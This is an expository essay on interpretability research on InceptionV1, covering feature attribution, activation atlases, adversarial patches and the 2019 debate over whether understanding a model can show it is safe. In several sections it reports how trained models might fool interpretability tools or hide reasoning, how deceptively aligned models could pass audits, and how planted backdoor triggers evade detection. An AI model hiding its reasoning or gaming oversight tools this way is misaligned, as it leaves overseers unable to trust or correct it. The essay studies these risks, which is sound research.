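Condensing credits to fit on a screen loses information even when the credits are correct. According to Olah and colleagues, tens of thousands of single neurons are too many to show, and understanding the many channels that each affect the output slightly would take hours of auditing. They therefore combined neurons, and they called the results lossy. An interface that adds up credit over all channels shows where in the photograph something mattered but not which detector responded, while one that adds it up over all positions shows the detector but not the location.

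Many small contributions can add up to more than a few large ones. Suppose the top ten channels of mixed4e each add 0.5 to a score and the other 822 each add 0.01. The top ten contribute 5 and the others 8.22, so a display of only the top ten would leave out most of the explanation.

Olah and colleagues also tried matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few patterns. In mixed4e, one photograph's activations form a table of 196 positions by 832 channels. Six patterns would need 6 × 196 + 6 × 832 = 6,168 numbers, about 4 percent as many as the full table. The usual procedure minimizes the squared error, so missing an activation of 1 entirely adds only a hundredth as much error as missing an activation of 10. A faint signal can therefore disappear from the summary even if it determines the network's output. As a partial solution, they proposed fitting the patterns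 to the attributions instead of the activations when the user cares about causes.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* noted that the patterns must be recomputed for each image and would not work well on another, so an auditor who understood those for one image would have to start again with the next. Labels in words also lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in how long or droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them, but the label "floppy ear" covers them all.

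Olah and colleagues hoped that later techniques would explain more of a model's behavior than theirs did. They also wanted interfaces that do not mislead users, a standard they compared to one that Jock Mackinlay had proposed for data visualization. An interface can fail this standard even if everything it shows is accurate. For example, a user who sees correct attributions for the top ten channels might wrongly conclude that the other channels don't matter.

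### Training on feedback from the interface

Olah and colleagues also proposed using these tools to train models. People can train a model by rating its answers, but some faults rarely show up there. A model may discriminate too subtly for a rater to notice, or decide in a way whose bad consequences never occur during training. If raters could see how the model reached a decision, they could reward it for having the right reasons. This kind of feedback later became part of the debate over safety plans.

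Safety researchers may have influenced the proposal. The acknowledgments thank six people for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. Three of them, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, helped write the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which the article cites as a promising way to train models for goals that are hard to define.

In an aside, Olah and colleagues warned that training a model to look right in an interface might end in "the model fooling us", and noted that related ideas went by the name "cognitive steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent. If raters penalize a classifier whenever the interface shows that it relied on a person's skin color, training can lower the penalty by making the classifier stop using skin color, or by spreading that information across many channels that each contribute too little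 for the interface to show. The penalty does not distinguish between the two. The danger is greater because almost all the techniques are differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate directly how each weight affects what the interface displays.

Later work found a similar problem in AI systems that reason in writing. In *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar describes systems that learn to hide their reasoning when training rewards them both for doing a task and for avoiding a certain behavior.

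This danger makes the earlier checks less informative about a classifier trained on interpretability feedback. In an ordinary classifier, an attribution method might miss one important channel in a hundred, more or less at random. Once training rewards the classifier for what the method shows, the remaining faults are more likely to be in the channels the method misses. Olah and colleagues recognized this, writing that such training puts their techniques "in the middle of an adversarial setting". They gave this and the high stakes in safety and fairness as reasons why people must be able to trust the interfaces.

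The article's closing promise of "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems" begins with "if we succeed" and follows a sentence about how much work remains to make interfaces powerful and trustworthy. The promise therefore depends on solving the problems in the trust section, and Olah and colleagues did not claim that their diagrams could already make a system safe. They also set no standard for success, which would have to differ by use. A diagram that helps an engineer find out why a network misread one photograph could already succeed even if its credits are rough, because the engineer can test the explanation. Interfaces for training would have to stay accurate while the model changes in response to them, which none of the article's three checks on neurons tested. Readers can easily overlook the "if" in the promise. The forum post *On Interpretability's Robustness* quotes the article's caveat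 about attribution as an example of authors admitting a limitation while some readers take the work for granted.

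## Activation atlases in 2019: detectors with two uses, and settings that change the map

In 2018, researchers still had no good way to choose which combinations of neurons to study. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used the combinations that fire together in a layer when a network processes photographs. Carter and colleagues collected a million of these from InceptionV1 and mapped them. They compared neurons to letters and common combinations to words, since people can learn far more about what English can express from words than from the alphabet.

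### From a million activations to one map

To make an atlas of a layer such as mixed4c, which has 14 by 14 positions, they did the following:

1. Run one million ImageNet training photographs through the network, and for each one keep the activations at a single random position, away from the edges. This gives a million lists of about 500 numbers.
2. Give each list two coordinates with UMAP, a program that tries to place similar lists close together on a flat plane.
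3. Draw a grid over the plane and average all the lists in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualization of each average and put it in its cell.
5. Label the cell with the class that its activations support most, according to attribution.

The result looks like a collage. In mixed4c, animal heads are at the top left, followed below by fur, legs, bare ground and then water. Text and people are on the other side.

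Each step loses information. Sampling keeps one of the 196 positions in each photograph. Suppose an odd pattern occurs at one position in one of every 10,000 photographs. The million photographs contain it 100 times, but sampling would catch it about 0.5 times on average (100 / 196), so there is roughly a 60 percent chance that the sample misses it. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough, which is probably true for common patterns. A pattern that appears in none of the photographs cannot appear on the map.

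Two coordinates cannot preserve all the distances between lists of 500 numbers, and UMAP mainly preserves local ones. The atlas seems to contain paths, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs and another along which the number of fruits increases. Carter and colleagues pointed out that they had traced these paths on the flat map and did not know what the paths looked like in the original space.

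To see the effect of averaging, suppose a layer has one neuron for fur and one for text. If a cell holds 99 activations of (10, 0) and one of (0, 10), the average is (9.9, 0.1), and the picture shows fur. If the cell holds equal numbers of each, the average is (5, 5), a combination that no photograph produced. This can happen whenever UMAP puts unlike activations side by side. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) wrote that averaging on the flat map may introduce errors because the layout distorts neighborhoods. Their tool groups activations in the original space, before any flattening.

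The fourth step uses the 2017 recipe of random shifts and rotations, so its images hide whatever those regularizers hide. It also needed a new objective. The usual way to visualize a direction v is to find an image that maximizes h · v, where h is the image's activations. With v = (1, 0), an image with h = (10, 10) scores 10, while one with h = (8, 0) scores only 8 even though it matches the direction exactly. Carter and colleagues multiplied the score by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. With the first power, the scores become 7.1 and 8, so the exact match scores higher. They also rescaled the activation space to "unstretch" it, which improved the pictures for reasons they did not fully understand.

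These steps don't check whether a finished picture produces the combination it stands for. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), which adapts the atlas to map everything that excites or inhibits a single unit, adds such a check by feeding each picture back into the network and coloring its border according to the unit's activation.

The labels are also averages, taken over whatever else was in each photograph. In early layers the attributions are very small, and Carter and colleagues called the top classes there "fairly arbitrary".

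### Settings that change the map

The researcher also has to choose a layout method, its settings and a grid size. Carter and colleagues wrote that UMAP and t-SNE were both reasonable choices but could give different results, and that the map can be very sensitive to their settings. They compared the grid to the bins of a histogram and warned that the wrong size can "hide important features in the averages". In the fur and text example, a finer grid might give the lone text activation a cell of its own. As a partial remedy, some of their atlases use a finer grid as the user zooms in.

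They also tried k-means and two other clustering methods in place of the flat map. A cluster's center is by definition close to activations that the network produces, while a grid cell's average may not be. They preferred the grid, partly because it allows zooming and partly because the pictures of the cluster centers were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". The grid is a reasonable choice for exploration, but it gave up some assurance that the pictures were faithful to the network in exchange for making them easier to read.

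Atlases of different layers do not line up, because similar features land in unrelated places. Atlases of two slightly different models do not line up either, and Carter and colleagues wrote that it is hard to take anything away from comparing them. An auditor who had studied one version of a model would have to start again after the next round of training. An atlas shows which combinations of neurons occurred, but not how neurons could combine in new ways.

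The atlas showed things that single neurons did not. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained two networks on handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and one with 2,048. Both were 99.0 percent accurate. In the wide network, pictures of randomly chosen single neurons were unreadable, but the atlas had separate regions for fours with a closed top and sevens with a crossing line. The narrow network's atlas had no such regions. Gilboa and Gur-Ari judged the pictures by eye, but as a control they also built an atlas from the raw images, which was less clear. Someone who inspected neurons one at a time would have concluded that the wide network was unintelligible.

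### Locomotives, air tanks and baseballs

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compare two classes. They kept the activations that mattered to either class, placed them from left to right by which class each one favored, and used t-SNE to group similar ones vertically. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", clear tubes appeared on the snorkel side. The diver side showed something round, shiny and metallic that had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks.

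In a comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", the shark side included something that looked like a baseball. Attribution linked it to many kinds of ball, most strongly to "baseball". The detector seemed to respond both to red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. "Activation Atlas" called such detectors "multi-use" because they react to very different concepts that look alike.

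Four of the article's five authors had helped write the 2018 article that introduced the word "poly-semantic", but they did not use it here. There are good reasons to distinguish a detector with two uses from a polysemantic one. Olah and colleagues later argued that no shared feature connects the furry legs and shiny car fronts that activate unit 55, the cat-and-car neuron. An air tank and a locomotive's boiler, however, are both shiny metal cylinders. "Shiny metal cylinder" would be a fairly accurate label for that detector, much as "fur-like texture" covers both dogs and a spoon. The detector may have a single meaning that matches none of the 1,000 classes.

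The second difference is that unit 55 is a single neuron, and later layers can use its neighbors to distinguish cats from cars. A multi-use detector on an atlas already combines many neurons, so if it still confuses two things, the other neurons have not separated them. A network can therefore classify correctly even when one of its neurons is mixed and hard to interpret, but if the atlas is accurate about the baseball, the network itself should make mistakes.

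The atlas averages the activations in each grid cell, so if baseballs and shark mouths produced distinct activations that fell into the same cell, the average would wrongly look like a detector with two uses. Pasting real baseballs into photographs tests for this error, because the result does not depend on the grid.

Networks also reuse detectors in harmless ways. Carter and colleagues found it reassuring that the same activations for the sea contributed to "seashore", "starfish" and "sea lion". People notice the baseball because it seems out of place next to a shark, but they would be much more likely to miss a harmful reuse that looked natural.

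### Pasting baseballs onto whales

"Activation Atlas" reports that when a small baseball was pasted into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball it became "baseball". A detector used for both sharks and baseballs would produce this pattern. Suppose the whale photograph starts with scores of 10 for whale, 9 for shark and 2 for baseball, and each unit of baseball adds 2 to shark and 5 to baseball. After one unit the scores are 10, 11 and 7, so shark is highest. After three they are 10, 15 and 17, so baseball is highest.

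They then tested ten sample patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 of 5 photographs. With the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each patch, this rose to about 1 in 2. The second figure is suitable for judging an attacker, who can try every corner, but it overstates how often a baseball in an arbitrary place would cause the error.

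A patch might also work merely by covering up the whale, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise, which is the right control for covering. A photograph of an unrelated object, such as a teapot, would be a useful further control. It would show whether any clear object in the corner makes the model more likely to label a whale a shark.

Carter and colleagues reported that they had tested one model, that some comparisons between classes revealed no such patches, and that some of the suspicious pictures led to patches with little or no effect. Patches that a computer optimizes to fool a network work far more reliably, but the researchers valued theirs because people had designed them from an understanding of the model.

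OpenAI's announcement, by Olah and Schubert, gave different figures. Adding noodles to the corner of a photograph of a frying pan made the network answer "wok" 45 percent of the time, and some patches based on overloaded detectors succeeded as often as 93 percent of the time. These figures are consistent with an average of 2 in 5, but someone who read only the announcement would probably overestimate how well a typical patch worked.

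The noodle case involves a different fault from the baseball case. The noodle detector may work perfectly well, but noodles are not part of a wok. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. OpenAI emphasized this case because it resembles problems of fairness and bias, in which a model relies on something that correlates with the right answer but does not cause it. Google's announcement, also called *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, described the baseball as a "shortcut" and did not mention safety or auditing.

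Later work eased the worry that these results applied to only one model. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated the search for such patches. Their program generates artificial patches that fool the network, searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activations inside it, and tests the best candidates. They tried to reproduce all nine earlier attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, including three from the atlas article, and found working patches for each. They used ResNet-18 rather than InceptionV1, and in most cases their patches resembled those that people had found. At least some of these faults therefore probably come from the training data or the choice of classes rather than from InceptionV1 itself.

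Casper and colleagues also noted that these attacks are much easier between related classes, such as two sea animals or two pans. When they tried to make clothing look like traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs. Confusing a pedestrian with a traffic light would be more dangerous than confusing a snorkeler with a diver, but the atlas article's examples involve related classes.

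### Finding faults and missing them

A detector that fires for both locomotives and air tanks makes the model harder to read, as unit 55 did, but its odd label also helped Carter and colleagues find a real error in the model. Carter told VentureBeat that the link between noodles and woks was "something we didn't know about before it was revealed through the atlas". Such discoveries outweigh the confusion when the goal is to find faults, because checking a wrong label takes only a few minutes of pasting and testing.

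The people in the atlas have nearly uniform skin color. Carter and colleagues suspected that this reflects the training photographs, but averaging would also tend to even out skin colors. An auditor would therefore need to measure the network's accuracy on people with different skin colors before calling the uniformity a fault.

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) found no evidence that feature visualization could suggest useful patches for making a network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one.

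In its announcement, OpenAI contrasted neural networks with software that engineers can formally verify, and wrote that atlases gave "increased optimism" that strong interpretability of vision models is possible. The atlases support optimism about reading activations, since people used them to predict errors that then occurred. They are still far from formal verification, which covers every input a program can receive, because an atlas is more like a summary of what a program did on a million runs.

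Even for ordinary photographs, the search is far from complete. The 1,000 ImageNet classes form 499,500 pairs. At one minute per pair, an auditor would need about four years of working days to compare them all in a single layer.

A planted fault is even harder to find. Casper and colleagues tested this with an auditing game, in which one side hides a flaw and the other looks for it. One of the faults made a network answer "bullfrog" when a photograph contained a certain smiley face, and it worked 95.8 percent of the time. An atlas built from clean photographs would contain no smiley faces. In the training data, each patch of this kind appeared in one photograph in 3,000 and covered about 8 percent of the image. If an auditor sampled a million activations from that data, only about 27 would come from the area of the patch, and a coarse grid could average them away. Casper and colleagues also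 showed 1,000 people pictures from nine other methods, none of which assumes that the auditor already has images containing the trigger. No single method helped people pick the right trigger from eight options more than half the time.

Carter and colleagues ran their automated search on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. For all but one pair, they found a natural image that produced the intended wrong answer when pasted into at least one of 50 photographs. One success in 50 is a weak standard. Even so, when they compared two classes in the atlas and saw no patch to try, the network very likely had a weakness that the atlas did not reveal.

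## The 2019 debate over whether understanding a model could show it is safe

The activation atlas helped people find faults in InceptionV1, but it could not show how many they had missed. Eight months later, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger explained why Chris Olah expected such tools to do much better. Hubinger's post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making advanced AI do what people want. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking.) The post came out of long exchanges with Olah, but Hubinger warned that it was his own interpretation.

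Olah, who by then led the Clarity team at OpenAI, commented underneath that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He added that many of the ideas came from colleagues around Distill, not all of whom agreed with him about safety.

### Auditing before release

Hubinger lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, starting with auditing. Before releasing a model, its developers would examine it with every tool they have to see what it learned. It might have learned a proxy, something that merely went along with the intended goal during training. InceptionV1, for example, used noodles as evidence of a wok, which is harmless. If the proxy were dangerous, the developers would throw the model away and train another. Hubinger calls this a mulligan, golf's term for a free second shot.

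An audit can be worth doing even if its tools are imperfect. Suppose 20 percent of the models a developer trains have a dangerous flaw, and the audit catches 90 percent of the flawed models and never rejects a sound one. Of every 100 models, 2 flawed and 80 sound ones pass, so the share of released models with the flaw falls from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent.

A second attempt helps much less when training keeps producing the same flaw. If 99 percent of models have it, the same audit passes about ten flawed models for every sound one, so 91 percent of the released models are flawed. A network that learned its noodle rule from the training photographs would probably learn it again from the same ones, so the developers would also have to change the photographs.

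Hubinger limited the argument to AIs that are not actively trying to deceive the tools. The exception he had in mind was deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own goal and behaves well in training because that serves the goal. If half of the flawed models in the first example hide their flaw completely, 11 flawed models pass for every 80 sound ones, or 12 percent of those released. Ten of those 11 are deceptive. The audit removes most of the other flawed models but none of the deceptive ones, which worry safety researchers most. Hubinger had recently co-written a paper on how such models could arise, and he claimed only that the mulligan would help with more standard problems.

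### The auditing game

Olah's team wanted to find problems without having to "get lucky", and they measured their progress with a game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors. Olah hoped that people who could reliably win this game could also catch real alignment problems.

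In the game, unlike with the atlas, somebody knows the answer, so the players can measure how often an audit misses a fault. They need many rounds to measure this well, because an auditor who misses 10 percent of faults still has a 4 percent chance of winning 30 rounds in a row.

The dog and cat example is also hard to detect from pictures of single units. Every picture of a dog or cat detector could be accurate, because the fault lies in how later layers combine the detectors. An auditor could use attribution to list the detectors that raise the score for each of the 1,000 classes, and dog ears would stand out among the evidence for "rifle". But if the altered network gets its evidence of cats from a neuron like unit 55, which responds to both cats and cars, the auditor might assume the neuron was responding to cars, since photographs of soldiers often show vehicles.

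A colleague also plants only the faults they can think of. The colleague acts as the adversary but makes one change and then stops, and the network itself does nothing to hide it. Hubinger reported no results from the game in 2019. Researchers played versions of it with language models in 2025 and 2026.

### Feedback on how the model decides

Hubinger also discusses the proposal from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that people should train models on feedback about how they reach their decisions. He compares it to asking students to show their work, and quotes the 2018 warning that the model may fool its trainers. He accepts that such training could make a model look transparent when it isn't, but weighs this risk against the benefit of steering training away from models that nobody can read.

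Using the tools this way makes them less useful for auditing. In the first example above, the audit catches 90 percent of flawed models because nobody has trained them to pass it. After such training, developers would learn little from a final audit with the same tools. Hubinger lists both uses but doesn't discuss this conflict. Developers could reduce it by keeping some tools out of training and saving them for the audit.

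He suggests that model diffing could support this kind of training. It compares the concepts in two versions of a model, so that an overseer can follow what changes as training goes on. The Clarity team was working on it, but it was far from ready. Earlier that year Carter and colleagues had found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

### A translation into readable code

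To certify that a model is safe, an audit's tools would have to account for everything the model does. Olah believed this was possible in principle, which Hubinger describes as one of the biggest differences between him and others in AI safety. The tools would work like a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something a programmer can read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, which runs to tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. Olah believed this because networks seem to learn meaningful features, and because with enough effort people could "actually inspect every single neuron".

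That is hard to reconcile with what Olah and his co-authors had written two years before, that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. Someone translating the network into code neuron by neuron will reach unit 55 and have to write a variable that means "cat or car". The code can still be correct, because later lines can combine that variable with others to tell the two apart. But it is harder to read, and anyone checking whether the program treats cats in some forbidden way has to follow every line that uses the variable. Mixed neurons therefore cast more doubt on whether people could understand the code than on whether it would be faithful to the network.

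The effort is also large. InceptionV1 has about 6.8 million weights, and looking at each one for a second would take a person around 236 working days.

### The hypothesis that stronger models have crisper concepts

Such a translation is useful for safety only if it remains possible as models become more capable. Hubinger illustrates Olah's theory about this with a curve that Olah liked to draw. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper, up to about human level. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people. Hubinger thought this final decline in interpretability might disappear if people had AI assistants to help them.

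The post does not mention polysemantic neurons. It comes closest in a footnote about the left-facing and right-facing dogs, which are a harmless kind of mixture. The theory is about how clear a network's concepts are, and a network can have clear concepts and still mix unrelated ones in a single neuron. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, yet it classifies both well, so its concepts of them are reasonably clear and are mixed only in that neuron. If stronger networks are like this too, the theory can be true without those networks being any easier to read neuron by neuron.

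The post's evidence is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet. Olah based this on his impression from working with such networks, not on measurements, and the two networks differ in many ways besides strength. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has only about a ninth as many weights. If capacity is measured by weights, this fits poorly with the idea that confusion comes from a lack of capacity. The comparison may also have favored InceptionV1. According to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), researchers had tuned the settings of feature visualization mostly on that network.

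Zimmermann and colleagues also came closest to a direct test. They tested nine image networks, from InceptionV1 up to one with 89 million weights. Some had trained on about a million images, while others had first trained on 400 million. For each of 767 units, people saw examples that activated the unit strongly and weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs activated it more. When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80 percent on every network, compared with 50 percent for guessing. None of the other networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were somewhat harder, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent.

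Two later comparisons are less clear-cut. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores networks with computed measures that agree fairly well with human judgment. Among convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet and InceptionV1, smaller and weaker ones usually scored lower, as Olah would have expected. Vision transformers, a newer design, usually scored lower too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six recent vision models on three measures of interpretability, which correlated with ImageNet accuracy at −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.89 to be statistically significant, so none of these is.

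There are still some ways to defend the theory. AlexNet was not among the nine networks tested in 2023, so Olah may have been right about the pair he compared. And because the experiment tested single units, a strong network could have had crisp concepts and still scored no better if it spread them over many neurons. But the theory's curve rises and later falls, so almost any result fits somewhere on it unless somebody says in advance where the peak is. If the newest networks are already past the peak, then the peak came much earlier than Olah proposed, and the theory gives little reason to expect that we will understand more capable systems.

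There was hardly any evidence about the far end of the curve. A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, would fall on it. Olah said he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped people could understand them with effort. About a year later Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, returned to the Go example in a review of the post. He wrote that players had learned a good deal from strong programs' moves and estimates of who was winning but, as far as he knew, nothing new from looking inside the programs. He couldn't tell whether that was for lack of trying.

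### What a faithful translation has to match

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked whether "faithful" meant that the readable code would give exactly the same output as the network for every input, or only that it would capture the important parts. He doubted that an exact match was possible, because networks compute with continuous numbers and ordinary code works in discrete steps. He also did not see how capturing only the important parts would work. He suggested trying the idea on a toy network of about 100 neurons.

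Gabriel Goh, who worked on the Clarity team, replied after discussing the answer with Olah. He wrote that faithfulness comes in degrees and that rounding in computer arithmetic makes an exact match nearly impossible. As a working definition, he proposed that the interpretable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. Translators could round weights and drop those that make no difference, but an approximation that explained only the main tendencies would not qualify. He also thought people could read numerical code well, citing SIFT, a hand-written algorithm for matching images. About the toy network, he said the team was already working on "a fairly sophisticated vision model".

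Goh's test improves on judging pictures because it doesn't depend on whether a visualization looks convincing. It also covers the whole network at once, while a person inspects channels one at a time. A translation that left out half of what the network does would fail the test.

Final accuracy, however, is too coarse a measure for safety. Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 photographs in a test set show a dog and a cat together, and that the altered network from the auditing game labels them all as rifles. If someone translating the network into code overlooks this rule, the code will label those photographs normally and be up to 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the network. It will pass any test for lost accuracy, even though it omits the network's one dangerous behavior. Deleting the bed detector from a network that recognizes places had likewise barely changed its overall accuracy,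 though accuracy fell sharply on a few classes.

A stricter test would compare the two versions photograph by photograph. Two classifiers that are each right 70 percent of the time can disagree on as many as 60 percent of photographs, if they make their mistakes on different ones. The comparison would turn up the 50 photographs of dogs and cats for an auditor to look at. If the test set contained no such photographs, it would turn up nothing, and the auditor would face Dijkstra's problem again. To avoid that problem, a reader would have to be able to check in the code itself why the translation is right.

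Dai also had a worry that Goh did not address. Training a network, translating it into code, reading the code and then giving feedback on it is in effect a way to write a program, and it seemed to Dai a very inefficient one.

### More transparency without more security

Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, accepted that the work would make AI systems easier to understand and more useful, but doubted that it would make them secure. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* he asks the reader to imagine a prison that sends its prisoners to work in offices. If the guards start watching office block 17, the work there improves, but prisoners who planned to dig a tunnel there dig it in block 18 instead.

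Suppose the prison has 20 blocks and the guards watch 19. Prisoners who pick a block at random get caught 95 percent of the time, but prisoners who know which block is unwatched never get caught, and they would be just as safe if the guards watched only one. Partial coverage therefore works well against accidents but hardly at all against someone who knows its limits. In practice, watching more blocks probably still makes digging harder, since 40 prisoners in one block would attract attention. Pace claims only that greater transparency need not improve security.

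Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, replied that developers should avoid building a powerful adversary rather than try to secure one, and that transparency tools could help them notice early if a system was becoming adversarial. On this view, the tools would need to catch flaws that arose by chance, without an adversary trying to defeat them. Shah conceded that they would still have to be very reliable, because a single chance failure could produce an adversary that nobody could correct. He also said that his view assumed gradual progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if capability jumped suddenly.

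Shah's answer to Pace works only if developers leave the tool out of training. Shah himself noted that developers who train with transparency tools select for models whose bad reasoning the tools cannot detect. Feedback on process, the third benefit on Olah's list, has this effect when people give it carelessly, so it can undermine Shah's answer.

### What Paul Christiano hoped to guarantee

Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had thought about the deceptive case before Hubinger's post. In February 2018 he wrote about worst-case performance, meaning how badly a system behaves on its worst input. A powerful system that fails very rarely might do irreversible damage when it does, so good behavior on average is not enough. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which Hubinger wrote with Christiano's guidance, adopts the same standard, requiring the model to always behave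 acceptably and also to do well on average.

Christiano saw three ways to reach this goal: searching for inputs that cause failure, proving mathematically that there are none, and looking inside the model. He named *Feature Visualization* as an example of the third, three months after Olah and his co-authors published it. He did not mention the limits reported in the article.

He made the task smaller by distinguishing between two kinds of failure. In a benign failure the model is merely incompetent, as when it mistakes a spoon for a dog. In a malign failure it uses its intelligence to do something harmful. His argument for why people might be able to detect the malign kind runs as follows:

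1. A malign failure requires intelligent behavior.
2. The model is intelligent only because training made it good at the training examples.
3. A part of the model that does nothing on those examples therefore can't be intelligent.
4. So whatever would produce the malign failure is already active on the training examples, where people can look for it.

If this is right, an auditor has to understand only what the model is doing on data the auditor already has, not how it would respond to every possible input. The noise that regularizers remove from feature visualizations would also matter less, since a classifier's failure is benign when it mistakes static for a bell pepper. The argument is weakest at its last step. A model might check on every training example whether it is still in training, and people could watch it do so a million times without recognizing the computation. They would be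 even less likely to recognize it if it ran through neurons that also respond to several other things. Christiano himself called the subject extremely subtle.

Christiano's standard for success was lower than the word "guarantee" suggests. In a later discussion, another participant worried that a model could devote 1 percent of its thinking to a well-hidden plan for misbehaving, which only a complete understanding of the model would reveal. Christiano thought the understanding could be incomplete as long as people had a very good chance of noticing a catastrophically dangerous thought. One reader of the 2018 essay concluded that transparency adds some safety but doesn't guarantee it.

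Christiano was stricter than Hubinger about what developers should do after finding a problem. Repeatedly training against visible failures may remove only the ones developers can understand, so he advised treating a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously reworking the project. Retraining the same way and hoping for a better result would not meet that advice. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reports that, unlike researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Christiano was still relatively optimistic about using interpretability to check whether a model's own goals match the intended ones.

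### Strange pictures and moving goalposts

In his review Filan agreed that auditing, deliberate design and feedback on process were good reasons to work on interpretability. But he doubted whether people could come to understand powerful systems, and thought the post gave little support for the claim that they could. Better classifiers may seem to use concepts closer to human ones, he wrote, but people can't easily reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how a network builds them. Concepts that are easy to understand can also be hard to find. People understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of the brain.

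Filan then used feature visualization as evidence against its inventors. When the search for an image that excites a neuron has enough freedom, it produces bizarre, unrecognizable images, which suggested to him that people do not understand what the neuron represents. *Feature Visualization* already contained a partial answer, that neurons seem not to fire this way in real life. On that view, a person can know how a fur unit responds to photographs and still be unable to predict how it responds to static. Filan's evidence is compatible with "fur-like texture" as a description of the unit's ordinary use, but it refutes the idea that the label fully describes when the unit fires. A certificate of safety would need that full description.

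By then, Olah's team had published detailed studies of how InceptionV1 builds some of its features. Filan credited them with revealing something about the network's internals, but expected that examining weights and neurons by hand would not scale. A person inspecting one weight per second would need about 12 years to get through the largest network in the 2023 experiment.

In the original thread, Pace had suggested that Olah was optimistic because he kept making progress and saw no principled reason for it to stop, and Olah agreed. Olah wrote that people usually respond that he may understand vision models, but that models will be different if they have some other property, such as using language, making plans or being very large. He considered this a reasonable concern and said that progress might stall. But as he remembered it, many people in 2013 had thought that really understanding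 vision models was impossible, and he saw a risk of "moving the goal post".

This argument is persuasive about research. Critics who said that nobody would ever read a vision model's neurons were wrong about many of those neurons, and they should take that into account before predicting the same for language models. The argument doesn't help much with safety, because the standard there had not changed. Olah and his co-authors had themselves called in 2018 for interfaces trustworthy enough to check a model's reasons, and they had not yet met that standard even for InceptionV1. Olah, who had spent almost seven years obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks, also said he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

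### How each author treated the known limits

| Text | Neurons with several meanings | Pictures that mislead | Models that deceive the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger on Olah's views, 2019 | Left out, with the crisper-concepts theory in their place | Left out | Excepted from auditing, weighed for feedback on process |
| Goh's comment, 2019 | Left out | Avoided by testing accuracy | Left out |
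| Pace, 2019 | Left out | Left out | His main objection |
| Christiano, 2018 | Left out | Left out | Weighed, with a partial answer |
| Filan's review | Left out | Part of his case against the post | Left out, though he asked for results of the auditing game |

The safety researchers concentrated on deception, the limit they already knew from their own work. They hardly discussed the limits found by looking at actual neurons, even though Olah had helped to discover them and was answering questions in the thread. He had probably postponed them. He believed that enough effort would overcome such obstacles, and four months later *Zoom In*, which he wrote with colleagues, described polysemantic neurons as a major challenge. But someone who knew his work only through Hubinger's post would have read that InceptionV1 has clearer concepts than AlexNet, but not that one of InceptionV1's neurons responds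 to both cats and cars.

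## Later tests of whether feature visualizations show what neurons do

In 2019, people argued about what could be learned from pictures of neurons, but they had no measurements to settle the question. Researchers writing in Distill judged their pictures by eye, as did most of their critics. From 2020 on, researchers tested how much the pictures help people predict what a unit will do, and compared how networks respond to the pictures with how they respond to photographs.

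### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, started from the idea that a person who understands a unit should be able to predict what activates it. They used InceptionV1 and made their pictures with the 2017 method. A typical trial went like this:

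1. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine images that activate a channel very strongly. On the other side are nine that activate it least.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from near the top of the channel's ranking and one from near the bottom.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the channel strongly, and rates their confidence.

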